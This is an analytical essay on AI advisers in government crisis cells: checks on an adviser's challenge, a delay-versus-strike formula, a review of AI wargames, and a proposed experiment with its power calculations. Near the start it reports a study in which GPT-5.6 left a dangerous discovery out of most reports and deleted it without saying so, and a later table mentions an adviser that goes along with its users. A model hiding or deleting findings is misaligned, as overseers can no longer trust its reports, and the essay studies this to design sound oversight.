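| Find one source the system did not use | A radio operator asks the trawler's crew whether they saw flames before the explosion | Up to 5 minutes |
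| Name what would prove the challenge wrong | The adviser commits itself before the answers arrive | 1 minute |
| Prefer steps that can be undone | The cell holds the strike and moves other ships out of danger | No extra time |

The cell should ask for raw evidence because a summary can leave things out. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models of late 2026 by telling them that they had made several scientific discoveries and that their reports often leaked to the military. One discovery was potentially dangerous, but the models weren't told so. GPT-5.6 left it out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of runs it deleted the result and didn't report it. The other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, rarely deleted it and always said so when they did. A missing ship is a very different subject, but an adviser that expects its findings to start a war might leave out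 the one that points to an attack.

The officer should open only the few records the challenge depends on and the strongest record against it, because 4,000 lines of telemetry would leave a minister no better informed. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis.

An outside source is the most valuable check because it can expose old data, planted data and errors that several models share. It has to be outside the adviser's files and hard for the rival to reach. A second database that copies the ship's telemetry would meet neither condition. The call to the sensor station is still worth making, but it tests evidence the adviser has already used.

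The adviser should say what would prove it wrong before the evidence comes in, so that neither it nor the ministers can reinterpret bad news. It might say that it would withdraw the challenge if the sensor station found a torpedo on its recordings. If the log entry proved false, it would at least have to remove the alarm from its calculation. The cell has good reason to distrust an adviser that can't name anything that would change its estimate.

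With ten minutes, the cell can do all four. With three, it should skip the discussion, open the log entry and start the radio call, even though the answer may come too late. With less than a minute, it can only choose the step that does the least lasting damage if the challenge is wrong.

### When delay needs less proof than force

The final check suggests a general rule that a challenge should need less proof when it supports delay than when it supports force. The rule is attractive because a government can still order a strike five minutes later but can't undo one. Whether the rule holds depends on how much harm the delay could cause.

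Let *W* be the harm of striking an innocent rival, and *D* the harm of waiting if the attack is real and a strike would have prevented further losses. Waiting is better when:

chance of an accident > *D* / (*D* + *W*)

The earlier example set *W* at 1,000 units, a lost minute at 1 unit and the loss of a second ship at 300 units. The table shows the formula applied to two messages, "wait, this may have been an accident" and "strike, this was no accident".

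| Harm of waiting if the attack is real | Chance of an accident needed to justify waiting | Chance of an attack needed to justify striking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units (five lost minutes) | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 300 units (a second ship) | 23% | 77% |
| 1,000 units (as bad as a wrongful strike) | 50% | 50% |

When waiting does little harm, even a weak challenge justifies a phone call. The advantage of pausing to call shrinks as waiting becomes more dangerous, and it disappears when delay would do as much harm as a mistaken strike. A leader who wants to be 85% sure before striking is in effect treating delay as a little over a sixth as harmful as a mistaken strike.

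In the patrol ship case, the rule supports delaying the strike. The target is a submarine base, and bombing it would not stop a submarine already at sea. Waiting five minutes for the sensor station therefore does little harm even if the attack was real, and the 31% chance of an accident is far more than enough to justify the wait. It would still be enough if a strike could save the second ship, but the 18% chance under the lower estimate of the alarm's strength would not.

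The rule fails when the decision is whether to move the second ship out of danger. If moving it would waste 10 units after an accident, but leaving it in place could lose 300 units after an attack, the cell should delay the move only if it is at least 97% sure of an accident. The message that justifies holding the strike is no reason to leave the ship where it is. Israel's leaders faced a similar choice in October 1973, when the mistaken estimate favoured waiting. Calling up the reserves unnecessarily would have been expensive, but much less harmful than being caught unprepared.

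Petrov's case fits the rule, even though missiles from the United States would have arrived within about half an hour. Soviet submarines and some land-based missiles would probably have survived, so the Soviet Union could still have retaliated after waiting for the radar. Launching in response to the false alarm, which was caused by reflected sunlight, would have started a nuclear war.

A rival that knows the rule could exploit it by feeding the adviser one doubtful signal after another, each triggering another five-minute hold. The cell should therefore allow only one hold for each important new piece of evidence and tie each hold to a named check. If a second fire alarm arrives in minute 31 through the same telemetry link as the first, the officer should first ask why it took so long.

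## Testing in a wargame whether leaders update

Nobody has tested the crisis cell's timetable, required replies and checks together, and a government can't wait for a real crisis to find out whether they work. It can instead test them in a wargame, in which people play decision-makers in a simulated conflict. Researchers have run several wargames involving AI since 2023, but in the best-known ones no AI adviser told the players they were wrong about what had happened.

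Most wargames can't isolate a cause. At the US Army War College, Wilcox and Metcalf watched teams use AI but had no team without it for comparison. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for experimental wargaming instead. Organisers simplify the rules, change one thing at a time (such as whether players have AI decision support), and repeat the game dozens or even hundreds of times. These simplified games lose some of the realism that makes wargames worth playing.

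### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 with 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly split the players between two rooms with nearly identical briefings. One briefing described Purple's AI capabilities, and the other left them unknown.

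Purple's moves followed a hidden script over three rounds, from a standoff to a missile strike on the ally and then to attacks on Green's own airfields and early-warning radars. Players chose responses from 24 options. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military steps, in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, though, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks.

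CSIS reads the similarities as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with only 14 or 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to nearly 80% of players choosing an option. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis, so their choices weren't independent. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more observations.

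The AI in these games belonged to the enemy, so it didn't advise the players. In the first round, the players disagreed about whether Purple's actions were hostile, which gave them a premise to debate. By the third round, they all thought the actions were hostile. The script made this conclusion correct, so a player who had never considered another explanation would have appeared to judge the situation just as well.

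### Experts and language models in the same crisis

A larger game at Stanford tested whether language models would make the same choices as experts. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team first advised the president on when American ships could open fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The organisers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia. Each team then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

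China's attitude affected what the human teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in separate games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

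No expert in this game was given a model's assessment. The misfire contradicted what some teams had read about the weapon, but the organisers announced it as fact, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it.

The game also shows why a test of updating has to record what people believe as well as what they do. Among the human teams, 94% of those that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that first tried to calm things down. The aggressive teams may have kept a mistaken view of China, or they may have favoured force whatever they thought China wanted.

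### Two councils at George Mason University

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University adapted the Stanford scenario for two councils playing in parallel. People formed one council, and GPT-4 played every member of the other (Jaffer and Jones, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces blocked the ships coming to help it. Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately.

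The human council threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly favoured talks. China backed down against the human council but attacked two groups of Taiwanese islands in preparation for an invasion when it faced GPT-4. Each council played only one game, which isn't enough to show that GPT-4's caution caused the attack, especially as the Americans playing China were not fully separated from the human council's meetings.

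GPT-4 also suggested steps the human council had missed, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The human players said afterwards that they would have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if an aide or an AI had suggested them. This doesn't show that they would revise a premise, because a council can add an evacuation plan without giving up any belief, and the players were speaking after the game was over. Jaffer and Jones also noticed that GPT-4 mostly kept its initial priorities, while the humans changed theirs. An adviser may therefore also need prompting to reconsider its own first account.

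### The closest game of 2026

Most wargames published in 2026 address other questions about AI. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. Payne had models play each other, as did League and Dawson. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) begins with a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system developed courses of action, which are options rather than premises.

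A workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, came closest to testing whether leaders update. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups of military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also added AI warnings about points where bias could enter the decision. Participants tended to welcome AI output that matched their expectations and sideline output that contradicted them. One participant said the AI "confirmed what we were already thinking".

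If leaders behave the same way, it will be hard to get them to reconsider a premise. But much of the report records what participants thought real leaders would do, not what the groups did. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third round. The warnings were about bias in general, not about evidence that a particular account was false, and Pogrebna and Paul report no probabilities from before and after the warnings.

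As of early December 2026, no published game appears to test whether an AI adviser's challenge makes teams drop a false premise and keep a true one. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments as future work on how organisations use military AI.

### A game that would test it

Teams of five could play the patrol ship's crisis cell, with a head of government, a defence minister, a foreign minister, an intelligence chief and the official who runs the meeting. Every team would have 40 minutes and hear the same opening, in which the intelligence chief says a submarine attacked the ship. In half the games this would be true, and in the other half the ship would have had an engine-room accident.

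In both halves, the adviser would use the same words to dispute that an attack had happened, citing the fire alarm and the blank sensor record. In the accident games, a phone call would confirm that the alarm was genuine and the sensors were working. In the attack games, it would reveal that the alarm came from another ship and the sensors were switched off. Teams would therefore have to check the message, because they couldn't tell from its wording whether it was sound.

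The organisers would randomly assign each team one version of each feature:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI adviser | Human analyst |
| Timing | Minute 4 | Minute 20 |
| Form | Text on the shared screen | Read aloud, with a reply required in five minutes |

It is worth varying whether the advice comes from a human or a machine, because players in a 2023 exercise had more confidence in human advice. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) left the size of that gap for others to study. The timing of the advice also matters, because people may cling to a premise after acting on it. To make players feel committed to the premise, the foreign minister would phone an ally, played by an actor, in minute ten and explain what had happened.

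Each player would use a private slider to record how likely they think an attack is, with a reminder to adjust it just before the challenge and every five minutes after that. The main result would be the head of government's estimate. A few extra teams should have the alarm in their files but get no challenge, to show how often people drop the premise unaided.

### Scoring the estimates

Odds would be a better test of updating than a fixed drop in percentage points, because the same evidence moves very confident leaders by fewer points. A leader counts as having updated if the odds they give an attack fall to at most a quarter of their earlier value, since the fire alarm alone would justify a fall to a quarter. Someone who starts at 90% has to drop to 69% or lower.

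The rate of warranted updates is the share of leaders in accident games whose final estimate meets that standard. The rate of unwarranted updates is the same share in attack games, where the phone call should have restored their confidence. A leader who drops to 60% but returns to 90% after the call has not made an unwarranted update. The time to update runs from when the challenge appears until the estimate crosses the line for good. Some leaders never cross it, and an average that left them out would be misleading, so the organisers should report how many crossed it within ten minutes.

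Suppose 90 teams see the challenge only on a screen, while another 90 hear it read aloud and have to reply. Each team plays one accident game and one attack game. The table shows invented results for the screen teams and two possible results for the read-aloud teams.

| | Screen only | Read aloud, result A | Read aloud, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted updates | 27 of 90 (30%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
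| Unwarranted updates | 9 of 90 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 11 of 90 (12%) |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 38 points |
| Warranted updates within ten minutes | 12 of 90 (13%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |

In result A, reading the message aloud made leaders more willing to follow it whether or not its challenge was sound. In result B, it helped them tell sound challenges from unsound ones. A trial with only sound challenges would have given both results the same score.

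Result A could still be useful in some crises. Given the harms assumed earlier for a wrongful strike and a second lost ship, a 20-point rise in both rates does more good than harm if the premise has more than a 23% chance of being false. This assumes the updates are large enough to change the decision, so the organisers should also record the decisions.

### How many teams it takes

The number of teams depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose a better way of presenting the challenge raises the rate of warranted updates from 30% to 50%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is called 80% power. These choices supply the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the standard formula:

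teams per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

Two arms of 90 five-person teams each require 900 players in total. The players count as 180 observations, one per team, because teammates who have argued for 40 minutes don't form independent opinions.

These 900 people are enough only if each team plays both an accident game and an attack game. Otherwise, measuring unwarranted updates equally well would take another 900 people. The second game would need a different story, such as a blackout that ministers blame on a cyberattack, and the order of the games should vary randomly between teams.

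With the 48 teams of experts at Stanford split into two arms, an experiment would reliably detect only a rise from 30% to about 70% in the share of teams that update. A game with 900 players would be unusually large, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that had 580. Even 900 players would probably be too few to detect a modest benefit, because detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 teams per arm, or 3,500 people in all.

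The organisers can use the same 180 teams to test source, timing and form, since half the teams get each version of each feature. Testing three features separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 14%, so the organisers should name their main comparison in advance. The test would also reveal little about how the features combine. Finding out whether reading aloud helps an AI adviser more than a human one, for example, would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

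### Cheaper ways to get part of the answer

Testing people individually online would need 180 players instead of 900. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* varied the source of advice by changing only its label. It also tested whether people would enter a code within a time limit to get advice, a method that could measure how often a leader under pressure makes the effort to ask. Parakh and Feigh created time pressure with 30-second decisions and asked players afterwards whether that was long enough.

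Testing teams can also take few resources. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from AI, and then gave a final answer without knowing whether their first one was right. Comparing the two answers isolates what the suggestions changed. Governments could collect similar data from training cases they already plan to run by randomly assigning some groups to see the challenge on a screen and others to hear it read aloud.

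Shorter tasks are less like a crisis. A person alone at a laptop has no colleagues who have already agreed that it was an attack and no ally to call back. *Evidence of the unthinkable* describes a wargame about nuclear weapons and a survey with similar scenarios, and reports a statistically significant effect in the survey. A survey can therefore help researchers choose which version of a challenge to test in a full game, but they still need the game to find out whether it works on a team.

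Language models can help prepare the game. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargame designer, points out that most human games run only once or twice because they are so expensive, whereas models can play a scenario thousands of times beforehand. Those runs could reveal, for example, that one clue gives the accident away. But models shouldn't replace the players, because a test of updating depends on how different people react. The Stanford models, though much weaker than today's, failed to make pacifists and sociopaths behave differently. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

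### Players who expect a trick

Players in a wargame with an AI adviser will expect the adviser to matter, and many will guess that the obvious explanation is wrong. They may drop the premise because they suspect a puzzle, not because of the evidence. This suspicion would raise both rates of updating, but random assignment should spread it evenly across the arms. It would bias the comparison only if one version made players more suspicious than the other, as reading a message aloud might. The organisers should therefore ask all players afterwards what they thought the game was testing.

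They can also reduce the guessing without lying by telling players at the start that some information will be wrong, as in any crisis, and that the adviser has been both right and wrong in other games. A few routine messages about weather and fuel would make the challenge stand out less.

Organisers would mislead half the teams if they gave them all the same message but told half that it came from a human and half that it came from an AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers avoided this by using real human and AI advisers and telling participants that the study involved no deception, but the advisers could then say different things. For the patrol ship, an analyst and the AI could both assess the evidence beforehand and agree on one text, which either could honestly deliver. The study also found that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither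 source changed how much money they gave to charity. Asking players only whether they liked the adviser would therefore tell organisers little about whether the advice led them to update.

Asking players for an estimate before the challenge may change how they respond to it. Some teams could therefore give only a final estimate. If their estimates are about the same as the other teams' final estimates, asking beforehand had little effect on the result.

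### Standing in for ministers

Few ministers will spend a day on an experiment, and nobody could recruit 180 heads of government. Even the Pentagon struggles to get senior officials to attend wargames. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* opens with a game whose organisers invited four-star generals and under-secretaries, but substitutes came instead.

Mid-career officers and officials could play the 180 main games, and former ministers and generals could then play about ten more. Ten games are too few to measure a rate precisely, because if half of such leaders would update, anywhere from two to eight of the ten might do so by chance. But if none of the ten updated, the organisers would have good reason to doubt that the main result applies to people used to being in charge.

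The small games would be most useful for learning why people kept or dropped the premise. An article in War on the Rocks calls the debrief "analytically essential", particularly when a game runs only once or twice. A former minister might explain that the evidence was convincing but that calling the ally back felt impossible. That problem would call for a different remedy than a failure to understand the message.

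### Comparing staffs with and without AI

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls on the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without AI agents in every major wargame that uses AI, arguing that senior leaders lack credible proof of which tools help. The request is sensible, and the lack of comparison teams at the War College and George Mason shows why it is needed.

Scale AI, which makes the War College's Donovan system, is also a vendor, and the same document urges a "force-wide surge" in experiments with such tools. It recommends that comparisons of staffs with and without AI measure planning speed, plan quality, risk identification and staff performance under pressure. A staff could do well on most of these measures by quickly producing an excellent plan to strike an innocent country. The comparisons also can't show whether people resist the AI when it is wrong, unless the organisers plant some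 wrong advice. An office with no stake in selling or buying the software should choose the measures, write the scenarios and publish all the results, including disappointing ones.

### Signs that a real cell has stopped listening

A good result in a game doesn't guarantee that the arrangement will still work two years later, with different ministers and a new model. Inspectors could look for these signs in the cell's records of crises and exercises:

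| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Final estimates match the first ones exactly, even after a check has confirmed the challenge | Members fill in the form without thinking |
| In exercises, leaders accept sound and unsound challenges equally often | They respond to the adviser's reputation or manner instead of the evidence |
| Replies repeat a stock phrase, or the person named to check never reports back | Replying has become a formality |
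| The adviser raises no challenge in exercises that contain false premises | The model goes along with its users, or has lost access to the records |
| Challenges appear on the leader's screen after the orders have gone out | Somebody is holding them back, or the adviser is running too late |
| Leaders accept only challenges that support what they already wanted to do | They use the adviser for reassurance |
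| The adviser was off and nobody recorded who ordered it | Officials are avoiding unwelcome assessments |

A run of rejected challenges is not on the list because it proves little. If only 15% of an adviser's challenges are right, five in a row will all be wrong about 44% of the time, so a leader who rejected all five may have judged every one correctly. Real crises are too few, and their causes too uncertain, to show whether leaders update. Inspectors therefore need exercises, held at least twice a year, in which they know whether the premise is true but the cell is not told in advance.
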